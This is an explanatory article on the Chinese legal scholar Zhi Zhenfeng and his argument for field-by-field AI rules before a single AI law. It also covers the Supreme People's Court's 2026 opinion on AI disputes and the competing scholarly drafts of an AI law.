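# Zhi Zhenfeng: Chinese scholar of internet and AI law

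## Education, research post and move into internet law

Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) is a Chinese scholar of internet and artificial intelligence (AI) law. He is a research fellow at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy that also covers the humanities. He is also chief editor of the Blue Book on internet rule of law (网络法治蓝皮书). "Internet rule of law" is the usual Chinese term for making, enforcing, adjudicating and teaching law on online activity. He favours separate rules for particular uses of AI now and a single statute later.

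These titles come from an interview in *Legal Daily* (法治日报) of 3 July 2026, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). The interview also lists an honour, a special allowance from the State Council, China's cabinet. It gives no degrees, dates or earlier posts, so it remains unclear where and what Zhi studied, when he joined the Institute and reached his present rank, and whether he has held visiting posts.

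The date of his move into internet law is also unknown. The blue book shows only that he had made it by July 2026, when he was chief editor of a reference work on the subject, a job that normally goes to someone already established in the field. There is not enough evidence for a year-by-year account of his career, but his posts are informative once one knows what they are.

### The Academy, the rank and the blue book

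CASS was founded in 1977 and is directly under the State Council. Its institutes do academic research and write advice for Party and government bodies. The Institute of Law opened in 1958 within the Chinese Academy of Sciences and moved to CASS in 1977.

Some people who studied or worked at the Institute later held high office. China Vitae, a biographical database of Chinese officials, lists Xia Yong as the Institute's deputy director from 1998 to 2002 and its director from 2002 to 2004. He then became a deputy director of the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, which vetted draft regulations. Hu Zejun, a student at the Institute from 1982 to 1985, later became Auditor-General. Because the database covers only officials, it cannot show how often the government listens to the Institute's researchers.

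At CASS, "research fellow" (研究员) is the highest of four research ranks, above associate research fellow, assistant research fellow and research trainee, and is comparable to a full professorship. The translation is slightly misleading because "research fellow" often means a junior post in British or American universities. The rank is an academic grade and gives Zhi no power to draft or approve rules.

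Zhi received the State Council special allowance, an honour that comes with a small stipend. The scheme began in 1990, and ministries and provinces nominate specialists from every field. The award means that the state regards him as a senior expert, but it does not indicate which part of his work earned it. The year he received it is not established.

The blue book is more specific to his subject. Chinese research institutes use the label for regular reports on the state of one field, and CASS has published a large series of them through its own press. A typical volume opens with a general survey of the period, followed by chapters by different specialists, so a chief editor has considerable influence over which developments are covered and who writes about them. The year Zhi took over as editor and the number of editions he has edited are not established.

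### The regulator at the centre of the field

Much of what such a book has to cover comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content, data and many AI services. The same staff also serve a commission of the Communist Party under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

Chinese legislation has tiers. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws; the State Council issues regulations; ministries and regulators issue departmental rules (部门规章), which are binding but rank below both. *People's Daily* (人民日报), in *以法之力共护清朗网络家园* (2026) ("Protecting a clean online home together with the force of law"), described a year of work at every tier. On 29 July 2026 the CAC published a draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law written with other departments. A draft State Council regulation on children's use of the internet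 was also released for comment. At the departmental level, five departments issued interim measures in April on AI services that imitate human interaction, and three departments issued measures in June on assessing data-security risks. In July the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security reduced the duties of small businesses that handle personal information.

The CAC collects opinions on drafts through eight "legislative contact points" around the country. At the one in Shanghai's Hongqiao subdistrict, platform representatives, experts and residents met to discuss the regulation on children. One proposal was to ban endless scrolling and automatic playback for minors. The contact points have gathered more than 4,000 comments since 2025, according to the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, which does not report how many of those comments changed a draft.

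Enforcement takes up as much of the account as drafting. In one case, a blogger used AI to fake a video of a flood submerging a toll station and a blueberry farm in a city that was then dealing with real storms. The cyberspace authorities ordered the platform to act against the blogger's account, and the police imposed an administrative penalty on the maker of the video. On 3 August, the Supreme People's Court published model cases on livestream shopping, platform compliance and unfair competition. The account also includes a travelling legal education campaign, with sketches and bamboo-clapper rhymes about online fraud, because "internet rule of law" in official Chinese usage covers teaching the public.

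Zhuang Rongwen became head of the CAC in 2018. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* ("Better serving the country and benefiting the people through governance of the online ecosystem"), an article in the Party journal Qiushi, Zhuang (庄荣文, 2026) wrote that regulators used to deal mainly with information but now also deal with data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He added that they have moved from managing content to managing content, conduct and the actors themselves. He put the number of internet users in China at 1.125 billion at the end of 2025.

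This widening probably explains why a Chinese internet lawyer can move easily into AI law. Both fields have the same regulator and share many legal instruments, such as algorithm filing (算法备案), which requires certain providers to register their algorithms with the regulator.

Zhuang also calls the Party's overall leadership of this work the essential feature of the Chinese approach, and he repeats Xi Jinping's warning that a party that fails the test of the internet will fail the test of staying in power. Academic writing often also puts Party leadership first. In *习近平法治思想中的依法治网理论* ("Law-based internet governance in Xi Jinping's legal thought"), the legal scholar Chen Baifeng (陈柏峰, 2025) lists it as the first basic principle, followed by putting the people at the centre, joining law with moral education, and promoting development and innovation. "Rule of law" in the title of Zhi's blue book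 likewise refers to governing the internet through law, under the Party. Readers who take it to mean independent legal limits on the government will misread much of the literature.

### How internet law became an academic subject

The field is young, and law journals did a lot to establish it. Their editors choose which manuscripts go to reviewers and which subjects get their own column. A column matters for a new subject because younger scholars can see from it that they can publish work on the topic.

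Global Law Review (环球法律评论), a CASS journal, is a good example because it started so far from the subject. *创造中国法学的世界时刻* ("Creating a world moment for Chinese legal scholarship"), written by its editorial office for the 200th issue, recounts its history. The journal's forerunner in 1962 was an internal bulletin that translated Soviet and East European legal writing. From 1979 it appeared publicly as a journal of translations and gradually added Western and Third World law. It changed its name in 1993, and by then its main focus was European and American law. It took its present name in 2001, and the editors say it began only then to cover Chinese questions seriously alongside foreign ones.

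About a dozen years later the journal published *论互联网的规制体制* ("On the regulatory system of the internet") by Li Honglei (李洪雷), a colleague of Zhi's at the Institute, under the heading "theoretical frontiers". China then had 604 million internet users, a little over half the present number. Li argued that government should not be the only regulator. He said official regulation needed to become more lawful, more standardised and more open, and that the state should give industry associations more of the work and let them take part in regulatory decisions, while still encouraging and supervising them. He called this a cooperative system.

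Events went mostly the other way. By 2019 the state had a central leading group for cybersecurity, a Cybersecurity Law and an E-Commerce Law, along with tighter enforcement in content, consumer protection and online finance. Dai Xin (戴昕, 2019), in *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering social norms"), described this build-up and the thinking behind it: officials, academics and the public all tended to blame disputes online on a shortage of law, so the remedy was always more law. Dai accepted that formal rules had been in short supply for two decades. His complaint was that scholars had stopped paying attention to social norms, which also govern how people behave online. (Dai, now a vice-dean at Peking University Law School, is the other scholar in Zhi's July 2026 interview.)

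China continued to legislate, issuing its Data Security Law in June 2021. The law applies to data processing abroad that harms China's national security or public interests, according to *China introduces Data Security Law* (*Global Times*, 2021). A company that passes important data to overseas parties risks a fine of 100,000 to one million yuan. If core state data or national sovereignty is at stake, the fine can reach ten million yuan and the company may lose its licence.

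By 2023 some scholars had moved from calling for rules to calling for the existing rules to be better organized. Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2023), in *网络暴力治理的法治化转型及立法体系建构* ("The rule-of-law transformation of cyberviolence governance and the building of its legislative system"), addressed online abuse, by which she meant attacks on a person through insult, defamation, incitement or the exposure of private information. China already had provisions on these acts, but they were scattered across different laws, poorly coordinated, and left gaps on responsibility, penalties and redress for victims. Liu proposed a dedicated anti-cyberviolence law with supporting rules. Less than three years after the journal 法学研究 published her proposal, the CAC had released a draft law of that name for comment. There is no evidence that the article caused the draft, and public anger over suicides after online abuse would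 be enough to explain it.

### Zhi as a commentator on new law

In *为网暴“划红线” 首部专门性法律将填补哪些治理空白？* ("Drawing red lines for cyberviolence: what gaps will the first dedicated law fill?"), the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) asked Zhi, as an internet lawyer, and two other scholars to explain that draft. This was press commentary and gave him no part in the drafting. It is not established whether Zhi advises the CAC or another body, or sits on any official expert group.

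The draft lists four kinds of cyberviolence:

- the concentrated posting of abuse, defamation, incitement to hatred, threats or discriminatory material;
- the unlawful and concentrated posting of someone's personal information;
- persistent intimidation or harassment;
- other online violence that infringes lawful rights and interests.

Zhi approved of the definition, saying it clarified which rights were at stake, including reputation, privacy, portrait and personal information. He also saw it as an attempt to introduce a quantitative standard, since "concentrated" and "persistent" distinguish a campaign from a stray remark. He thought this helped balance punishing abuse against protecting ordinary speech and public criticism of those in power.

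The distinction is sensible, but "quantitative" seems a generous description, since neither word gives a number and the report mentions no threshold of posts, accounts or days. The fourth category is also open-ended. How well the law protects critics would depend on how police, platforms and courts interpret these terms, and CCTV News quoted nobody who doubted that they would do it well.

Of the other two scholars, Li Huaisheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained the heavier penalties for organisers and a new written warning that police could give in minor cases, and Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University pointed to a duty on platforms to stop offenders from registering again under new accounts. Zhi also said that a national law would bring together rules now spread over many laws and regulations, give them a single authoritative basis, and write into statute what regulators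 had already learned from practice.

Liu had made a similar diagnosis three years earlier, treating the scattered rules as a defect that a statute should repair. Zhi saw them as both a defect and a source of experience for drafting the statute. For AI, he likewise recommends starting with piecemeal rules and passing a statute later.

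## His argument for separate AI rules before a single AI law

Zhi set out his position on AI in the *Legal Daily* interview of 3 July 2026. Two days later, China Daily published an English version for foreign readers, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). The year's legislative plans from the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, both published on 11 May, prompted the interview.

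The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. It also promised faster work on rules for important uses and on separate subjects that all AI depends on, including data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and supply-chain security. The Standing Committee, which would have to pass any statute, was more guarded. It asked the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a reading as circumstances allowed. Zhi calls this a preparatory item, a category that does not guarantee a reading within the year.

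He took the plans as a sign that China was pursuing "high-quality" AI legislation. But he argues that a comprehensive law should come last, which fits awkwardly with the government's hurry to write one.

### The law China already has

Zhi first claims that China already has a good deal of AI law. At the base he puts the Civil Code and the Criminal Law, which apply to AI as they apply to anything else. For example, a person can sue over a faked video, and someone who clones a voice to commit fraud can be prosecuted for fraud. Above them he puts the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which deal more specifically with the security of AI systems and the data they use.

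He gives special weight to the AI provisions in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, as the law firm Merits & Tree (植德, 2026) noted in *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly"). He thinks they provide a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. That seems generous, because the main new article mostly commits the state to support research, build infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, and gives developers little to comply with.

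Departmental rules set out developers' actual duties, and Zhi names three sets. The first (effective March 2022) covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees in a feed. The second (January 2023) covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as swapped faces and cloned voices. The third (August 2023) covers generative AI, which includes chatbots. These rules, which all took effect within eighteen months, are what he means by "small, fast, flexible" (小快灵) legislation, short instruments that each deal with one problem.

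Regulators have continued to issue separate AI rules. In April and May 2026, according to Merits & Tree, ten departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI, and three departments issued a policy document on AI agents. The measures on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July.

### Three reasons for going field by field

Zhi argues that China should make separate AI rules now and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He says China is already doing this, so he is partly defending existing practice. He gives three reasons for the approach.

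One of his reasons is experience. China has made many short, targeted rules, and Zhi says that all of them have responded effectively to real problems in the industry. He also says that they "solved" problems of algorithm governance, generative AI risk and the misuse of facial recognition, but he gives no figures. Later that month, the CAC reported on the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. According to Merits & Tree's July issue, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The regulator can evidently use its rules, but so many violations three years after the generative AI measures took effect suggest that the problems have not been solved.

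Zhi's next reason is that the uses of AI vary widely. AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a shopping app, so rules for one field can be precise, while a law covering everything risks containing only empty principles. This is his best argument, but it fits the existing rules less well than he suggests. Differences between industries are a reason to write rules by industry, such as medicine or driving, but the three sets of CAC rules he cites are divided by technique. A hospital's chatbot and a shop's chatbot come under the same generative AI measures, and a single product that recommends, synthesises and chats can come under all three sets. Some questions also recur in every field, such as who is liable for harm and which data a developer may train on, and regulators would have to settle them again in each set of rules.

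His remaining reason is that court cases, local legislation and deliberate legal experiments will supply samples for a later national law. In July, Xiamen and Hangzhou both released draft AI regulations for comment, as Merits & Tree recorded. In October, the state magazine Outlook (瞭望) judged in a feature, *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local AI legislation scouts the way"), that such laws were preparing for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. But these samples are lopsided, because both drafts are meant to promote the AI industry, and cities have a natural interest in attracting companies. Chinese law also reserves the basic rules of civil law for national legislation, so useful samples on liability and property will have to come from the courts.

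### When would a single law be due?

The interviewer asked when a comprehensive national law would be appropriate. Zhi answered that it depends on three kinds of knowledge:

1. whether legislators grasp the inherent patterns of AI's development;
2. whether they know how industry actually uses AI, since only then can they decide what to regulate and how strictly;
3. whether they have a grip on current AI rules and how regulators apply them.

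These conditions are sensible but too imprecise to establish when a single law should be passed. Zhi gives no way to measure any of them and does not say who would decide whether they had been met, so two people could accept the whole list and still disagree by ten years on the timing.

The demand to understand how AI develops is the hardest of the three to apply, because the technology changes within months and a legislator who waits for its patterns to settle may wait indefinitely. The other two could more easily be turned into tests, though Zhi proposes none. For example, one test could be whether regulators have published enough enforcement data to show which duties work, and another could be whether the rules on generative AI have gone several years without major revision.

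All three conditions also concern what the legislator knows, not how badly a law is needed. Zhi addresses need elsewhere, in the formula that urgent matters go first and mature ones become law first, with continual adjustment afterwards. An urgent problem therefore gets its own short rule. This works if the problem is narrow, but less well if it falls between the rules or requires powers that a ministry cannot give itself.

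Zhi does not say whether he thinks the conditions are met now, so his answer fits both the State Council's plan and a long delay. Officials have continued to press for legislation. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, spoke of speeding up the AI law, according to Merits & Tree. In November the Beijing News (新京报, 2026) reported that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice, speaking at a conference on international commercial rules, had called for progress on AI-related legislation.

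### What he would do first

Zhi has four priorities for the next three to five years, and he emphasizes the supply of data, algorithms and computing power most. He wants rules on the lawful use of training data and on who owns data, how it may be traded and who gets the income. He says rules are scarcest in this area and that their absence here holds the industry back most.

Next he wants to strengthen algorithm filing, transparency requirements and safety assessment, and at a suitable moment to move them from departmental rules to a higher legal rank. He argues that this would give them more authority and make enforcement more effective. Where no law or State Council regulation covers a matter, a department can use its own rules to impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Courts reviewing an official decision must apply laws and regulations but only "refer to" departmental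 rules, so a judge can set a defective one aside. A filing duty in a statute could carry heavier penalties and would be harder to challenge.

He also wants clearer rules on how liability is divided among an AI system's developers, service providers and users, and better remedies for people the system harms. Finally, he wants China to turn its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles it issued in 2023, into practical measures, and to support exchange with other countries as far as national security allows.

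Most of this requires national legislation. Data ownership and civil liability are matters for a statute, and raising the legal rank of algorithm filing would take a law or at least a State Council regulation. Amendments to existing laws could do much of this without a single AI law, so the proposals are consistent with his call for separate rules first. But they put Zhi closer to the supporters of a comprehensive law than the slogan "separate rules first" suggests.

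Zhi advises that legislation should put innovation and development first, and he recommends regulatory sandboxes as part of this approach. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the rules. Zhi wants sandboxes, together with a mechanism for tolerating and correcting errors (容错纠错), to give firms legal room for trial and error. Sandboxes would also help meet his conditions for a comprehensive law, since a supervised trial is a good way for a regulator to learn how a product behaves in use. He does not specify which rules a sandbox could suspend, for how long, or who would compensate an outsider whom a trial harmed. It is also unclear whether the tolerance for error would protect companies, the officials who supervise them, or both. To limit the freedom firms would have, he asks for strict rules on collecting and using personal information,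 and for safeguards against algorithmic discrimination in jobs and services.

In 2023 the law journal 政法论坛 published Zhi's article *生成式人工智能大模型的信息内容治理* ("Governing the information content of large generative AI models"). The title treats generative AI as a matter of content governance, the CAC's original field, but none of his four priorities in 2026 is about content. His emphasis may have changed, or he may only have been answering an interviewer who asked about AI's "healthy development".

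### A false statement by a chatbot

Two months after the interview, on 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued the 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinion on hearing disputes involving AI in accordance with law"). It guides lower courts in applying existing statutes, and so is a test of how far existing law can go. When presenting it, the Court acknowledged that China had no dedicated AI law.

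Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a schoolteacher, and the chatbot falsely answers that a court convicted the teacher of fraud. The parent believes it and tells other parents. The teacher wants the statement stopped and wants compensation from the company that runs the chatbot.

The teacher's claim rests on the Civil Code, which protects reputation. Under Article 3 of the opinion, liability depends on fault unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, so even if the statement was false and did damage, the judge has to ask whether the company was careless. Relevant factors include the setting in which the system is used, how autonomous it is, how widely harm could spread, and what the company did, or technically could have done, to prevent it.

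The company will reply that it cannot check every answer in advance, and the Court largely accepts this. Its research director, Zhou Jiahai, explained that output depends on training data, model parameters and the user's input, and that there is far too much of it to screen piece by piece. Cheng Zijiao (程子姣, 2026) approved of this reasoning in a Beijing News commentary, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* ("The top court draws red lines for AI, and with them certainty for innovation"), arguing that the law should require a company to do what it can but no more.

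The Court therefore adapted a rule from internet law. Article 1195 of the Civil Code gives platforms a "safe harbour", which generally protects them from liability for what their users upload if they act promptly once the victim gives notice. Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"), explains why this rule could not be applied unchanged. A chatbot's model generates a false statement afresh, so there is no stored copy to delete and no link for the victim to report. Under Article 7 of the opinion, the teacher's notice must contain preliminary evidence and the teacher's real identity, but it needs no web address. The company must then promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the statement. If it fails to, it is liable for the damage.

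Proof is difficult because the chatbot may give a different answer the next day. Sun notes that when a party offers AI output as evidence, courts should consider how the user worded the prompt and whether repeated tests give consistent results. The company holds the logs, and if it refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the teacher's account of their contents.

If the rumour is spreading fast, the teacher can also apply for an injunction under Article 8. The Court's example, reported by China Youth Daily (中国青年报, 2026), is a woman whose face someone has put into fake sexual content. The applicant needs evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, and the court can order both the user and the AI provider to act. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said on the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (央视新闻, 2026) that the Civil Code already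 provided for such injunctions and that they must not go further than necessary.

But if the parent disliked the teacher and worded the prompts to produce the accusation, the parent is liable for the harm. The company can also be liable if it ignores a notice.

The weak point is the time before the notice. If the chatbot repeated the false conviction to hundreds of people before the teacher heard of it, the company has a good defence for that period. The "red flag" rule in Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes an exception for obvious cases, so a platform that knew or should have known of an infringement is liable without any notice. The opinion has no article on this. People's Court Daily (人民法院报, 2026) reported in *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology is no exemption card") that the Court's adjudication committee said it does not rule out applying Article 1197 to AI companies. But Article 1197 was written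 for cases where users misuse a service. In the teacher's case the parent asked an innocent question and the model made the conviction up, so a court would have to stretch the rule to cover it. The same report mentions two earlier "hallucination" cases. One provider was found not liable, while another, whose AI had invented a criminal charge, was found liable.

The term "necessary measures" also needs to be more specific. Filtering the teacher's name might block accurate answers and affect everyone who shares the name, while retraining the model could take far longer than the teacher can wait. Judges can, and probably will, decide case by case what the term requires.

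### What the courts cannot settle

Even without an AI law, judges can thus decide who is liable, what a victim must prove, and how quickly a company must respond. They have also applied some of the tolerance Zhi asks for when deciding liability. Cheng points out that in disputes over open-source software, a court may excuse a developer who gave code away free and openly described its functions and safety risks.

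Courts cannot impose strict liability without a statute. Sun distinguishes AI in physical products such as self-driving cars, which comes under product liability, from AI that only outputs information. Even a medical or financial chatbot normally stays under the fault standard, though its provider owes more care. Legislators would have to pass a law to make such a provider liable regardless of fault. Civil courts also act only once there is a dispute, so they cannot require every developer to test a model before release or set up a regulator to check the results.

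The Court deliberately left open whether copyright protects AI-generated content and whether a developer may train a model on other people's works without permission. Li Jian, who heads the Court's intellectual property division, said in China Youth Daily that opinion had been sharply divided during the drafting. People's Court Daily reported that the Court plans to guide judges through reference cases and written answers, and to make rules once it has more experience. The Court did take a position on personal information. Under Article 6, training on a person's lawfully public information generally does not infringe their rights if the use is reasonable and they have not refused, but consent is needed if the effect on them is significant.

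This is close to the process Zhi described, in which courts gather experience and legislation follows. Its drawback is that developers and authors may face years of uncertainty while a court waits for consensus. The lawful use of training data is at the top of Zhi's list, yet the Court felt least able to decide a central part of it. Legislators drafting a comprehensive law would face the same disagreement, but they could settle it by choosing a position.

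### Severe risks

The harms Zhi named in the interview were misuse of personal information, algorithmic discrimination and abuse of algorithms. He said that China should guard a safety "bottom line" and had already begun to build a system to prevent risks across the whole life cycle of AI, but he did not say which risks he meant. He did not discuss loss of control (AI systems escaping effective human direction) or mention other catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and nobody asked him about them.

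Zhi uses the word "controllable" (可控) twice in his answers, and it is easy to misread because the meaning changes. One use is part of the official formula for dependable AI, and the other is in a phrase about technological self-reliance, which concerns dependence on foreign suppliers.

Loss of control over AI can be discussed publicly in China. When the Supreme People's Court presented its opinion in September, it quoted Xi Jinping's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve. Zhi's own view on the subject is not established.

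## Where he stands among Chinese scholars of AI law

Chinese legal scholars have disagreed since 2023 about whether the country needs a single AI statute. Zhi thinks it does, but that the statute should come later, which was a minority view until recently. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and within a year two groups of academics had written complete drafts. In May 2024 a Beihang University journal published a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (杨建军等, 2024). Its editors observed that pressing ahead with an AI law had become the mainstream academic view.

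Scholars at Zhi's academy, CASS, are on both sides, so he does not represent a common CASS position. Zhou Hui, of the same institute as Zhi, led the team that wrote one of the two drafts. Zhou Hanhua, also at CASS, argued in 2024, two years before Zhi's interview, for starting with low-ranking rules on the "small, fast, flexible" model.

### The CASS model law

Zhou Hui's team published its draft in August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft is a proposal from scholars and has no legal force.

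Its main mechanism is a "negative list" of AI products and services. A new National AI Office would draw up and update the list, weighing a product's importance to the economy and society against the harm that an attack or misuse could cause. A company needs a permit before it starts research and development on anything on the list. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans. The Office has ten working days for a preliminary review and then 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. If a technical change or a new group of users alters the risk, the company must apply again. Working without a permit can cost it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

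A company that is not on the list can launch before filing. It then has ten working days to give the regulator its contact details, the types of algorithm it uses and its own safety assessment.

The draft also includes a regulatory sandbox, which Zhi wants too, and a tougher liability rule than the current one. If an AI product harms someone and the company has neglected its duties under the law, the company must pay unless it proves it was not at fault. The Supreme People's Court's opinion also bases liability on fault but has no general rule shifting the burden of proof to the company.

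The list's effect depends on which products it covers, and the draft names none. Two of the five commentators in DigiChina's forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, made this point. One of them, Mingli Shi, warned that a long or vague list could hold the technology back. Shi also doubted that a new office would by itself end the rivalry between regulators, which Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water". China's 2021 privacy law had made the CAC the coordinator, but several agencies still shared the work. Lawmakers would have to take powers from existing agencies as well as give powers to the new office.

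The other, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the translation, noticed that the draft deals with risks from the most advanced models. The draft would require developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses) to have an independent supervisory body made up mostly of outsiders, and providers on the negative list to ensure that a person could intervene or take over at any time. Zhi mentioned nothing comparable in his July interview.

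Later versions were easier on industry. The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0, issued in April 2024, added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, as Global Times reported in *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Zhou Hui explained the changes in the Beihang symposium. Outside the list, only providers above a certain number of users would have to file, and companies that only did research would be exempt. People who gave open-source AI away free could have their liability reduced or removed. Developers would get new copyright exceptions for training data. The team has since released a third version, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, whose date is not established. Zhi is not among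 its thirty credited authors.

Zhou Hui wants a statute because China's existing AI rules have too low a legal rank, which limits what they can cover and which tools regulators can use. Zhi says much the same about algorithm filing, which he wants to move to a higher legal rank "at a suitable moment", but he and Zhou disagree about how long China can wait to fix the problem.

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law helped write the competing draft, with scholars from seven universities. The draft reserves the heaviest duties for "critical AI", meaning AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. It also allows the use of copyrighted material for training in most cases, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of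 the People's Republic of China*. By April 2026 Zhang's emphasis was different. In *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), an article for foreign readers, Zhang wrote that China's approach stood out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems and not for a single overarching law. This description is close to Zhi's view, though Zhang may still want a statute.

### Two later arguments for a statute

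In a speech to lawyers and AI researchers on 20 September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of the law school at Tianjin University, called for China to speed up a "basic law" on AI. Chen Bin (陈彬, 2026) reported the speech in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss how to solve the legal problems of the AI era"). Li's reason is that AI now acts in the real world as well as processing information. As AI agents take part in markets, they raise problems of property, contracts, platform liability and proof in court. He wants the law to classify risk both by where a system is used and by what it can do, and to set out how an agent is identified, authorised, recorded and controlled.

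Agents are a difficult case for Zhi because a single agent can act in several fields. Ordering medicine, paying for it and arranging delivery involves health, finance and transport, and the agent's owner may never have approved the purchase. A short departmental rule could require the agent to carry an identity and keep records, but a ministry cannot settle whether the owner must pay, because that is a question of civil law. An amendment to the Civil Code might settle it, and Chen's report does not explain why Li thinks a basic law is necessary.

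Wang Yi (王怡, 2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trustworthiness"), starts from a different problem. Wang Yi, an editor at Zhi's institute who also teaches law, thinks the debate has stalled because everyone treats efficiency, safety and innovation as rivals and argues over how to weigh them. Wang Yi proposes trust as a way to avoid this dispute, and argues that people who trust a system will use it and share data with it, while companies that trust the regulator will invest. Safety alone is not enough, because a product can meet every technical standard and still frighten people who cannot find out how it reached a decision or how to challenge it.

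Wang Yi therefore proposes a dedicated law whose stated purpose is to make AI trustworthy. It would sort AI into high, medium and low risk and adjust the duties to the setting. A high-risk algorithm would need compulsory filing and a substantive review, while an ordinary one could file after launch. A hospital would have to explain a diagnosis in some detail, but a shop would only need to describe roughly how its recommendations work. Liability for systems in public use would be mainly strict, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

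The proposal addresses Zhi's fear that a general law would consist of empty principles. Wang Yi accepts that a statute cannot keep up with technical detail and wants it to contain only minimum rules, such as a ban on algorithmic discrimination, which stay valid when the technology changes. Regulators would write and update the rest. Others who support a statute make similar arguments. In the Beihang symposium, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that the law should be general rather than detailed and leave driving and medicine to industry rules. Much of the disagreement with Zhi is therefore about whether to pass the general law or the specific rules first.

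Trust is a less convincing guide to supervision. Wang Yi would measure it partly through user surveys and complaints, and would inspect highly trusted companies less. But people can trust a bad product, and regulators would look least at a popular company with a hidden fault.

### The case for waiting

Mei Xiaying, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, reaches the same conclusion as Zhi by another route. Mei (2025), in *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law*, gives three reasons why the time for a unified law is not fully ripe:

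- legislators have not finished changing how they think about the subject;
- law responds to technology late and only to a limited extent;
- a unified law for a new field has to be both new and systematic, which is a demanding standard.

Zhi's conditions are mostly about facts, which short rules and court cases can gradually supply. Mei thinks lawyers lack the right concepts. He wants to build AI law on two concepts, the deep-learning algorithm and the relationship between humans and machines, and he considers neither ready. More departmental rules would help considerably in meeting Zhi's conditions but would do little to develop the concepts Mei wants.

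Mei argues that transparency, accountability and explainability do not yet form a coherent theory, and will not until someone opens the "black box" of deep learning. If Mei is right, Zhi's plan to raise the legal rank of transparency requirements would give more authority to an idea nobody has worked out. Mei is more definite about the relationship between humans and machines, arguing that humans should stay in charge and that the law should not treat AI as a person.

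Like Mei, Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) takes a cautious position. It recommends "moving fast in small steps", which is close to Zhi's own formula.

### Dai Xin's framework

In the same *Legal Daily* interview as Zhi, Dai Xin agreed that China had built up useful experience, which he traced to the regulation of social media, games and e-commerce. But he thought legislation should concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers. One would name the social values and interests that everyone in the AI industry must take seriously. The other would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

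Dai did not say when China should pass such a law, so he should not be counted among those who want one now. His proposal weakens Zhi's case for waiting, although neither man made this point. Zhi's conditions make sense for a law that tells developers what to do, since a legislator who misunderstands the technology will write bad duties. A law that divides authority among regulators requires less of that knowledge. If a chatbot gives medical advice, legislators can decide whether the CAC or the health authorities have final authority without knowing how the next model will work. They mainly need to understand the existing regulators, which China has had several years to study.

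The proposal also fits Dai's 2019 complaint about the habit of answering every online problem with more law. Such a framework would leave room for regulators, companies and social norms to supply the content. But it would have to define powers firmly, or it would become the list of fine principles that Zhi warns about.

### Gaps and overlaps

The most serious objection to Zhi's sequence is that separate rules leave some problems uncovered and regulate others twice. Wang Yi makes this objection and adds that scattered rules define the same terms differently and contradict one another. Cheng Ying gave some evidence for the objection in the symposium, reporting that businesses commonly found it hard to tell how the assessment of large models related to the ethics review of technology, and that the two partly overlapped.

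In the interview, Zhi addresses the gaps but does not discuss overlap. He admits that there are "key" gaps, naming data flows, intellectual property and the division of liability, and says that China should fill them within the existing framework of separate rules.

Zhi's reasons suggest a reply to the concern about overlap, though he does not make it himself. Legislators can see from separate rules where duties conflict in practice, and a department can amend its own rule faster than the legislature can amend a statute. An early statute might also add to the confusion. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer in DigiChina's forum, found that the CASS model law overlapped with Chinese data protection law and could leave companies with several filings and security assessments to reconcile.

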